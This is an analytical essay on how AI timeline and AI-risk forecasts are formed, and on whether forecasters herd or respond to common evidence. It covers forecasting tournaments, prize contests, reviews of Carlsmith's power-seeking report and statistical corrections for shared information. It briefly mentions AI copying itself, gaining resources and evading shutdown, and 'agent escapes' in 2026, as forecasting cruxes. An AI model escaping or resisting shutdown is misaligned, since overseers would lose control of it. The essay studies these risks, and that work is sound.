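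The XPT is fairly good evidence that the two groups didn't herd towards each other, but either group could have herded before the tournament started. Among the experts, 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The reading material on AI risk also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, close to the experts' first median of 6%. That may be a coincidence, since superforecasters with the same reading material said 0.5%. Who agreed to take part also matters. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were simply wrong, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks.

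### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY, in the third row, tests whether a model can understand long passages of text.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
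| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. These errors weren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models raised all four results, and anyone who underestimated it would have forecast too low on every question. The timing was also unlucky, since participants last updated their forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

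On climate technology, both groups erred in the other direction, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

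In both AI and climate, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have done better because they knew more, or just because they shared a tendency to be optimistic about their own subject. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Their errors weren't all shared, though. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, so many individual errors must have cancelled out. The median still underestimated AI progress because too few people had overestimated it. Even so, individual forecasters did no better overall than two simple rules, one predicting no change and one continuing the existing trend.

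Participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the scores are little evidence of who is right about extinction. Avital Morris and the institute had already noticed that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to many of the short-term questions while disagreeing strongly about extinction. Events up to 2030 can't settle a disagreement about 2100 between people who expect the same things by 2030.

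### LEAP's forecasts since 2025

In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A proof found with AI settled one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. An expert who said 60% was right that AI would probably do this by 2040, but wrong about the timing. If the experts thought a breakthrough equally likely in every year, a 60% chance by 2040 implies less than a 10% chance by November 2026. Individual experts' forecasts varied widely, so some were further off than others.

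Another forecast nearly came true while the survey was still open. In April and May 2026, respondents to a LEAP survey predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median predictions of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and three among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast and was about nine-tenths of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

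The experts' forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months, which was METR's estimate of the trend in March 2025. The trend among more recent models had been faster. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the doubling time at 4 months, and his *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland put it at 4.5 months. At those rates, a time horizon of 1.5 hours would have grown to about 5.5 to 6.5 hours by the end of the year.

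LEAP's experts and the public gave nearly the same answer. A simple explanation is that people in both groups started from the current figure and roughly doubled it. The experts may all have been following METR's older trend, but most of the public had probably never heard of METR. The groups differed more on when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The superforecasters, who had been the more sceptical group about AI's test scores in 2022, now expected this milestone earliest.

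Some forecasts have underestimated AI progress, but *AI 2027* described faster progress than actually occurred. In April 2026, its authors estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the scenario with the superforecasters' predictions might have given a minister a more accurate forecast than either alone.

### Who changed their minds?

LEAP asked panellists in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, so it's possible to see how individuals changed their minds. They answered on Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", on which credit cards score 7 as a technology of the decade, electricity 8 as a technology of the century and agriculture 9 as a technology of the millennium. The table shows the average expected score for people who answered both times.

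| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both surveys, 74% changed their answer by no more than a point, 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more than that. Much of this movement cancels out in the averages. Superforecasters used to think AI was most likely to be a technology of the decade, but by spring 2026 their most common choice was a technology of the century.

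Kokotajlo and Lifland have published longer records of their forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives their median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the earlier dates are for slightly different milestones.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap in years |
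|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | 4 |

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his date 29 years earlier, while Kokotajlo moved his by one. Lifland's stated reasons are mixed, although the dates alone make it look as if he gradually adopted Kokotajlo's view. In July 2022 he moved to 2050 because he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, the same tests that surprised Steinhardt's forecasters. By the end of 2024 he had moved to 2032, partly because of high scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and partly because of early results from the project's own model.

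Some of Lifland's reasons were social. In 2021 he deliberately discounted short timelines because he thought people who go into AI safety are biased or selected towards them. By mid-2024 his forecast was 2035, and he thinks this was at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Few forecasters admit to this kind of influence, so his admission doesn't show that he is more easily influenced than others.

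In February 2025 Kokotajlo also moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028, mainly because he was convinced by an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing, though he thought recent events had probably made him receptive to it. That August he gave a date of late 2029 after a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The published record doesn't show how much of the change came from good arguments, which are a sound reason to revise a forecast, and how much came from hearing someone else's number.

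Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, says short timelines "swept the AI world" in early 2025, after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. He says forecasts then lengthened in the second half of the year, until they were even longer than before those models came out. In February, Kokotajlo was already moving his date later, against the trend. By the end of the year, he and Lifland had both moved their dates later, along with much of the field.

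In April 2026 they both moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier. They cited METR's new measurements, the rapid growth in the use of coding agents and, in Kokotajlo's case, how impressive he found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated AI research was coming soon. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected it by 2029, that would have been good evidence against it, so some people expecting it must be some evidence for it. This reasoning is sound, but if some of those researchers had shortened their own timelines after reading *AI 2027*, the two forecasters would be treating their own forecast as new evidence.

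People also describe their views relative to Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. One forecaster, in a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), first said their own dates lay between the two. After checking their numbers, they decided they were pretty close to Lifland on both main milestones, and added that their views weren't very stable.

### Herding or common evidence?

Shared evidence and herding change forecasts in different ways. Suppose three people expect AGI in 2030, 2040 and 2050. If they all see the same impressive test result, they might move to 2028, 2037 and 2046, which shifts their average from 2040 to 2037. If they instead herd towards one another, they might move to 2033, 2040 and 2047, which narrows the range but leaves the average at 2040.

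| | Common evidence | Herding |
|---|---|---|
| When people move | Soon after the news, even if they haven't seen anyone's new forecast | After other people publish forecasts, even if there is no other news |
| Who moves furthest | Whoever found the news most surprising | Whoever was furthest from the group |
| Direction | Mostly the same way, even if that takes some people further from the group | Towards the group, from both sides |
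| Effect on the range | It can narrow or widen | It narrows |

Herding towards one prominent person is harder to detect, because it can move everyone the same way. If most forecasters had simply followed *AI 2027*, their average would have moved earlier, just as it would if they had all seen the same news.

Forecasts can also move together simply because time passes, even if forecasters don't influence each other and no surprising news arrives. Someone who always sees a 7% chance of AGI arriving in the next year has a median arrival date about ten years away. Each year without AGI moves that date back a year. Everyone who forecasts this way will publish later and later dates. So part of the lengthening of timelines in late 2025 may just reflect that AGI hadn't arrived yet.

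LEAP's average forecasts fit the idea that experts and superforecasters responded to the same evidence better than the idea that they followed each other. The experts already expected AI to matter more than the superforecasters did, and they then raised their forecasts, moving away from the superforecasters' earlier position. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which fits either explanation, since they may have been more surprised by recent progress or may have been catching up with the experts.

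The 15% who went up and the 11% who went down are harder to interpret. If the people who went down had started unusually high, they might have been herding towards the middle, or their answers might just vary randomly from month to month, in which case an extreme answer would tend to be followed by a more ordinary one. The institute could check whether the overall range for the same 264 people had narrowed, since herding would narrow it and random variation wouldn't.

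Joint errors don't require herding either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that scores on ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles, rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to just 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. This led many people to expect that real progress would take years, but OpenAI's o3 solved most of the puzzles before the end of 2024. Anyone who had expected the slow progress to continue would have been wrong, whether or not they had discussed it with others. Karger similarly says of the XPT that it's very hard to tell a flat line from the beginning of an exponential curve.

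The XPT has much of the data needed for a proper test of herding. Researchers could compare the forecasts people made alone with their final ones on the 38 settled questions. If the range narrowed, the discussion helped if the median also became more accurate; otherwise people probably herded, as the students in Zurich did. Researchers could also use the S statistic to check whether final forecasts ended up too close to the consensus. The institute's summary reports how accurate people were but includes no such test, and the handful of questions about AI may be too few for a firm answer.

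Metaculus could provide a larger sample, because it keeps a dated history of its crowd's forecasts. Researchers could measure how far the crowd moves in the week after METR publishes a new measurement, and compare this with weeks in which a well-known forecaster announces a new forecast but little else happens. If the crowd moves about as much in both, it is probably following people as well as evidence. But well-known forecasters often change their forecasts because of the same measurements, so there may not be many weeks in which the announcement is the only significant news.

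A correction to a shared source would be easier to interpret. In July 2025 Lifland moved his date from 2031 to 2033, partly because the AI Futures Project had found mistakes in its timelines model. Anyone else who moved their date because of the corrections must have been relying on the model, since the corrections changed nothing about AI itself. Many people post dated forecasts online, so researchers could check how many changed theirs later that summer and whether they cited the corrections. They would have to allow for other news from the same month, including evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down, which Lifland also cited.

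## What has been done to obtain independent estimates?

Funders and researchers have tried to get estimates that don't just repeat what their own circle believes. Some paid outsiders to challenge their views or review their work, and others changed how forecasters give their answers. Statisticians have also developed methods to correct for information that forecasters share, but nobody seems to have applied them to AI timelines.

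### Paying for disagreement

In September 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed or changed its views on AI. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, published three of his own probabilities and the changes to them that would win a prize. He defined AGI as AI that could do any job a person can do, for $25 an hour or less.

| Claim | Beckstead's probability | Prize if it fell to | Prize if it rose to |
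|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humans lose control of it and go extinct or lose much of their potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |

Anyone whose published analysis moved a probability to one of these thresholds would get $500,000, and larger shifts would earn more. Beckstead thought better answers could save the fund from wasting hundreds of millions of dollars.

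A prize like this mainly counteracts selection. Half a million dollars might persuade an economist who thinks AGI is a century away to spend months explaining why the fund is wrong. But the fund itself would have judged whether an entry had changed its mind, and it planned to rely partly on people it trusted to point out entries worth reading. Beckstead realised that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake, so he arranged for a panel of superforecasters to look for entries that deserved a prize and hadn't received one.

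Beckstead's starting probabilities weren't independent either, because he relied heavily on research by Open Philanthropy. Treating the two funders' opinions as separate would therefore count much of the same work twice. One commenter worried that entrants would attack arguments the fund didn't hold, and that the fund would then take the unclaimed prize as strong evidence that it was right.

Nobody found out. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that it was very unlikely to pay the prizes.

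Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 for six winners. It published the range of its judges' probabilities, which was about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and about 5% to 50% for existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). It kept the judges' names secret so that entrants wouldn't write for a particular judge. However, the judges were all its own employees, and it said that its published work on AI broadly represented their views.

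Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports that the contest attracted 135 entries. At least four of the six winning essays argued for lower risk or later dates. One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued from interest rates. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates would be high. Rates weren't high, so investors apparently expected neither.

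Bond prices are some of the most independent evidence on AI timelines, because most bond traders don't take their views from AI safety forums. But the traders may not have thought about AGI, in which case bond prices are weak evidence even though they are independent.

Changing a judge's beliefs counted for two-thirds of the marks, yet Schukraft's announcement gives no new probabilities. Listing each judge's estimates before and after the contest would have shown whether the essays changed their beliefs. Schukraft also cautions that the judges didn't agree with everything in the winning essays, and that another panel could reasonably have picked different winners.

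Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, which Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It hadn't funded the tournament, but it had since recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute.

### Outside reviews of one report

Open Philanthropy also paid people to check an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, then one of its researchers. In a report he made public in April 2021, Carlsmith broke the risk from power-seeking AI into six steps. He gave each step a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. By May 2022 he had raised this to more than 10% (Carlsmith 2022, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*).

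Twelve of the reviewers whom Open Philanthropy asked to assess the report agreed to have their estimates published. Although they had all read the same report, their estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to at least 77%, from Nate Soares of MIRI, with a median of about 3%.

The reviewers were familiar with the subject and with each other, though. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo (65%) and Eli Lifland (30%), later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* also invited reviewers to email or call Carlsmith while reading. This would have cleared up misunderstandings, but it also gave him a chance to persuade them.

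An outside reviewer's estimate can go out of date as quickly as anyone else's. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a form dated August 2021, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% and the chance that the necessary AI would be feasible by 2070 at 25%. Less than three years later, he published "Situational Awareness", which argued for AGI by 2027.

For a second check, Open Philanthropy reports that it signed a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters read the report and gave estimates separately. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and everyone could update their answers in May 2023. The table compares the medians with Carlsmith's original estimates.

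| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, working alone | Superforecasters, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is feasible to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power than ones that will but still look worth using | 40% | 50% | 58% |
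| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six happen | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much more optimistic about the rest. They expected dangerous AI to be feasible, tempting to build and hard to make safe, but they thought people would probably stop it before it took over. So two people can agree on timelines and on how hard AI is to control, and their estimates of the chance of disaster can still differ fivefold.

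After discussion, the superforecasters' estimates were further from Carlsmith's on every step but closer to his overall. Some of this may be because new people joined. It also shows how much the answer depends on how the question is asked. The superforecasters' final medians for the six steps multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of their direct answer. Someone who gives each of six steps a 70% chance ends up with a 12% chance that all six happen, which may be far lower than their direct estimate would be. Soares thought Carlsmith's structure pushed estimates down in this way.

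Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about AGI without the six steps. They gave it a 12% chance of arriving by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming it arrived by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential by 2200. Beckstead had given 15% for almost the same question, and would have paid $500,000 to anyone who persuaded him to lower his estimate to 7%.

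Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. But he reasoned that if higher numbers from them would have made him more confident, lower numbers should make him at least a little less confident. This is a good test for anyone who commissions an outside review, because a review isn't worth commissioning if it could only confirm their view.

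The review reduced the influence of selection and friendship, since superforecasters don't generally work in AI safety. But they still shared a common source, because all of them had read Carlsmith's report and answered his questions. Samotsvety Forecasting, a group with a strong record, also says that most of its forecasters had at least read the report, and that they discussed it section by section. Comparing its estimates with the superforecasters' would therefore mean comparing two groups of people who had read the same report.

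### Keeping first answers private

Good Judgment's procedure resembles the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Experts answer privately, and a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons. The experts then revise their answers, usually several times. Because the answers are anonymous, experts don't have to contradict a senior colleague in public and don't know which answer came from the most famous person on the panel.

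The IDEA protocol, which ecologists have often used, is named after its four stages: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each person researches the question and gives a private estimate. A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names, and the group discusses why they differ. Each person then privately gives a second estimate, and the facilitator averages them. The group doesn't have to reach a consensus.

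Both methods reduce the pressure to protect your reputation, and stop people copying each other's first answers. But someone who has already read *AI 2027* will still be influenced by it. Members of a Delphi panel who see only the group's median may also move their estimates towards it without learning anything, as the students in Zurich did. IDEA reduces this danger by having people explain their reasons. It also records the first estimates, so anyone who suspects that the discussion made them worse can go back to the originals.

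Hastie, Burrows and Xia (2016), in *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments*, note that most tests haven't found dramatic benefits when group members share information before making their judgements, so the discussion may not be worth having. A minister short of time might do nearly as well by collecting and averaging private estimates.

Prediction platforms have a similar problem, because visitors usually see the crowd forecast first. Metaculus hides its crowd forecast for a while after a question opens, so that the first few answers don't influence the rest too much. Zhi Da and Xing Huang tested a stricter version on Estimize, a site where people forecast company earnings. When users saw less of what others had predicted, their forecasts were less accurate on average, but the consensus was more accurate. Estimize decided to hide other people's forecasts starting in November 2015.

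That result makes it hard to decide whether to show forecasters the crowd's forecast, since those who look at it benefit while everyone who uses it loses. It may also be too late to hide much of what the crowd thinks about AGI, because Metaculus's best-known questions on it have been open for years and newspapers quote the answers. The platform could start again with a new question that defines AGI differently, at least until people began treating it as equivalent to the old ones.

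AI models are another possible source of outside forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a preliminary leaderboard on which 17 AI submissions rank above superforecasters. You can also choose what evidence to give a model and ask it the same question a hundred times. But its training data probably includes many AGI forecasts, and different models tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred answers could amount to very few independent ones.

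### Making opponents work together

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute took almost the opposite approach, putting 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk in contact for eight weeks and asking them to work out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

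The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's views. By the end, both groups could describe the other side's arguments well. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, hardly moved:

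| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned participants' drop from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. A good crux has to be both informative and uncertain. Suppose someone thinks there's a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if AI does learn this and fall to about 16% if it doesn't, an average change of between five and six points. An event that would greatly raise her estimate but has almost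 no chance of happening would be a much less useful crux.

The table shows how four possible events would affect each group's median estimate of catastrophe.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if it doesn't | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.1% |
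| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 6% | 32.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 16.7% | 1% | 0.02% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% | 23.8% | 0.12% | 0.1% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would lower its estimate of the risk to 6% if researchers such as Paul Christiano became much less worried, but the sceptics wouldn't change theirs at all. The sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold if superforecasters became more worried. So both groups were deferring, at least in part, to people they trusted. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the more likely explanation is that they would assume those people had learned something important, but it hasn't ruled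 out a wish to fit in.

This is among the best evidence that people's beliefs about AI risk depend on one another's, because people stated in advance whose opinion would move them and by how much. If Christiano and two colleagues halved their estimates, a survey might find dozens of researchers less worried, and most of them would be reacting to the same three people.

METR's possible finding was the best crux for bringing the two sides together. Concerned participants gave it a 25% chance and sceptics 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. The agent escapes of 2026 don't quite match the finding in the question, but the institute could usefully ask the sceptics again.

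By the two groups' own estimates, learning whether some dramatic events had happened would barely narrow their disagreement. One such event was AI solving new mathematical problems by 2030, to which the concerned group gave a 10% chance and the sceptics gave 20%.

Most of the gap came from longer-term expectations. The concerned group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, of AI causing extinction or other severe harm within the next thousand years. They also disagreed about how likely AI is to develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. These disagreements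 reflected different views of what counts as evidence. The concerned group put more trust in long theoretical arguments, and the sceptics in the fact that the world usually changes slowly.

The procedure tests whether people disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments, and for these 22 people that was mostly not the reason. It can't show how common either view is, because the institute picked people for disagreeing. The project also depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, which paid for it and whose staff recommended some of the concerned participants. The sceptics' preparatory reading included essays by Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-head. If anything, these ties should have pulled the sceptics towards Open Philanthropy's views, so it's striking that the sceptics barely moved.

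In 2025 METR and the institute used a similar approach on a narrower question. They asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up at least threefold before 2029. METR reports medians of 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. They then asked both groups what their forecasts would be if tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The experts said 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%, which closed most of the gap.

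This kind of question separates two causes of disagreement. The superforecasters agreed with the experts about what such an AI could do to the pace of research, so much of their disagreement must have been about whether it would exist. METR can also use the answers to decide which test would be worth building. Both groups already expected AI to beat people at day-long research tasks by 2027, so a test of that would have provided little information.

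The agreement did not extend to questions about society. The experts' medians were above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. METR treats the numbers as no more than suggestive, because only 18 people took part and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. But as in the earlier project and the Carlsmith reviews, people agreed much more about what AI will be able to do than about what will happen afterwards.

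### Correcting for shared information afterwards

If forecasters have read the same report, it may still be possible to reduce its influence on their average. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) propose asking each person for their own estimate and their guess at the average of everyone else's estimates.

Suppose a large panel of advisers has read a report that gives 2032 for AGI. Each adviser also has private evidence, which suggests different dates to different advisers. Those dates average 2040, which turns out to be correct. If every adviser gives the report and their private evidence equal weight, their estimates average 2036. The report is only one piece of evidence, but it gets half the weight in the average however many advisers there are.

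Each adviser then predicts the others' estimates. She knows they have read the report but hasn't seen their private evidence, so her best guess at the date it supports is her own estimate, which is 2036 on average. She therefore expects the others to land halfway between the report's 2032 and her own estimate, and the predictions average 2034. Because the predictions are closer to the report than the estimates are, the gap between the two averages shows whether the private evidence supports an earlier or later date than the report.

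The simplest correction, minimal pivoting, moves the average by the size of that gap, away from the predictions:

corrected estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction of others)

This gives 2036 + (2036 − 2034), or 2038, which removes half of the four-year error. To remove all of it, you would have to know that the advisers gave their private evidence a weight of one half, and divide the gap by that weight. In practice nobody knows the weight, and a guess that is too low would make the correction too big.

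Rilling (2024) suggests in *Neutral Pivoting* doubling the correction, which gives exactly 2040 here. Rilling proves that, with a large enough crowd and the same assumptions, this is the biggest correction of its kind that is never expected to do worse than the plain average. On 12 real datasets, including calorie counts, grocery prices and basketball results, the doubled correction always beat the plain average, and on eight of them it beat every other method tested. For the calorie counts, the typical error was 419 with the plain average, 399 with minimal pivoting and 382 with the doubled correction.

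None of the 12 was about AI, and AI timelines may not meet the assumptions behind pivoting. People have to report honestly, know roughly what everyone else has read, and weight shared and private evidence sensibly. Their private evidence also has to be right on average, with independent errors. If the advisers have each come across METR's time horizons separately and think of them as private evidence, pivoting will treat this second common source as independent knowledge and push the average towards it.

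Catastrophe estimates are even harder to correct. In Palley and Soll's experiments with biased coins, minimal pivoting helped less when the true probability was close to 0 or 1, because people's answers drifted towards 50%. Minimal pivoting can also produce impossible probabilities when people overestimate how worried others are, as some did in the 2022 tournament. If a panel's own estimates averaged 3% and its members expected the others to say 7%, the corrected probability of catastrophe would be −1%.

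In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a related method for questions with a few possible answers. It selects the answer that is "surprisingly popular", meaning that more people choose it than the group predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect many others to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, and the method selects it even though most people said yes. Across several kinds of question, the method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

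Suppose 40% of advisers on a panel say AGI will arrive before 2035, but on average the panel predicts that only 25% will say so. The method would choose "yes", against the majority. It can overturn a consensus completely because it picks an answer rather than producing a number, as pivoting does. This works when the minority knows something the majority doesn't, but a minority who hold an odd theory and know that most people reject it can produce the same pattern. Unlike the capital of Pennsylvania, the date of AGI can't be looked up, so it would be hard to tell which kind of minority you had found.

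Both methods would take little effort to try. LEAP could add one question asking panellists to predict the panel's average. Researchers could then test whether pivoting improves forecasts that resolve within a year, before anyone relies on it to forecast AGI.

### What public bodies produce

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the nearest thing to an official international view. About 100 experts contributed to its first full edition, in January 2025, and roughly 30 countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominated members of its advisory panel. The writers had the final say over its contents, which gave them some independence from the governments that commissioned it.

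The writers described the disagreement among experts without taking a vote or giving a joint probability. On losing control of AI, for example, they reported that some experts find it implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. This approach protects dissenters from pressure to agree, and a minister who reads the text won't mistake one camp for the whole field. But a reader can't tell how many experts are in each camp or where they got their views, so three positions held by three independent groups can't be distinguished from one position held by almost everyone and two held by a handful of people.

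Government AI institutes mostly test models. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation measure what models can do in areas such as hacking and biology, often before release. Neither seems to have published its own estimate of when AGI will arrive or how likely a catastrophe is. The UK's Government Office for Science came closer in 2023, when it described five scenarios for AI in 2030, but it didn't say how likely each one was.

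Testing can make forecasts more independent. Institutes that measure how quickly models improve, using their own tasks and staff, give forecasters evidence besides METR's time horizons, and a mistake in one set of measurements needn't appear in the other. However, the institutes rely on AI companies for early access to models, so they aren't fully independent of those companies.

Officials may also have a good reason not to publish a date for AGI. Journalists, companies and other governments would quote it, and it could soon become the most widely copied source. A government could avoid this by collecting forecasts privately. Since 2020, the UK has run Cosmic Bazaar, an internal forecasting tournament in which officials from many departments predict world events. The government could use it to ask them when they expect AGI.

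## When should agreement guide policy, and would more disagreement help?

Most ministers can't commission new forecasts, so they have to decide how much to trust existing ones. Philosophers have long argued about when a second expert's agreement should make an outsider more confident, and their debate applies quite directly to AI timelines.

### Does a second opinion from the same source count?

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. An outsider who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers, however many there are. This is true even if the guru is usually right and his followers are therefore just as reliable as he is.

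Goldman's argument uses Bayes' rule, under which you multiply your odds on a claim by a ratio: how likely you would be to hear the new evidence if the claim were true, divided by how likely if it were false. For two people who both make the claim, the ratio has two parts:

combined ratio = (chance the first makes the claim if it's true ÷ chance if it's false) × (chance the second agrees with the first if it's true ÷ chance if it's false)

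Suppose a minister thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2035, and a forecaster tells her that it will. He would say this 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it weren't. His forecast is therefore twice as likely if it is true, and her confidence rises to 67%. An official then agrees with the forecaster. If the official would agree 90% of the time whether or not the forecaster was right, his agreement gives her no new evidence and her confidence stays at 67%. If he would agree 90% of the time when the forecaster was right but only 60% of the time when the forecaster was wrong, his agreement is 1.5 times as likely if the forecast is right, and her confidence rises to 75%.

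An official's agreement with a forecaster can add no evidence even if he doesn't always copy the forecaster. He might follow the forecaster only 40% of the time, but if he is no more likely to do so when the forecaster is right, he is what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector". To add evidence, he needs some chance of catching the forecaster's mistakes, either through evidence of his own or by thinking critically about the forecaster's reasons. Goldman concludes that a small group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other.

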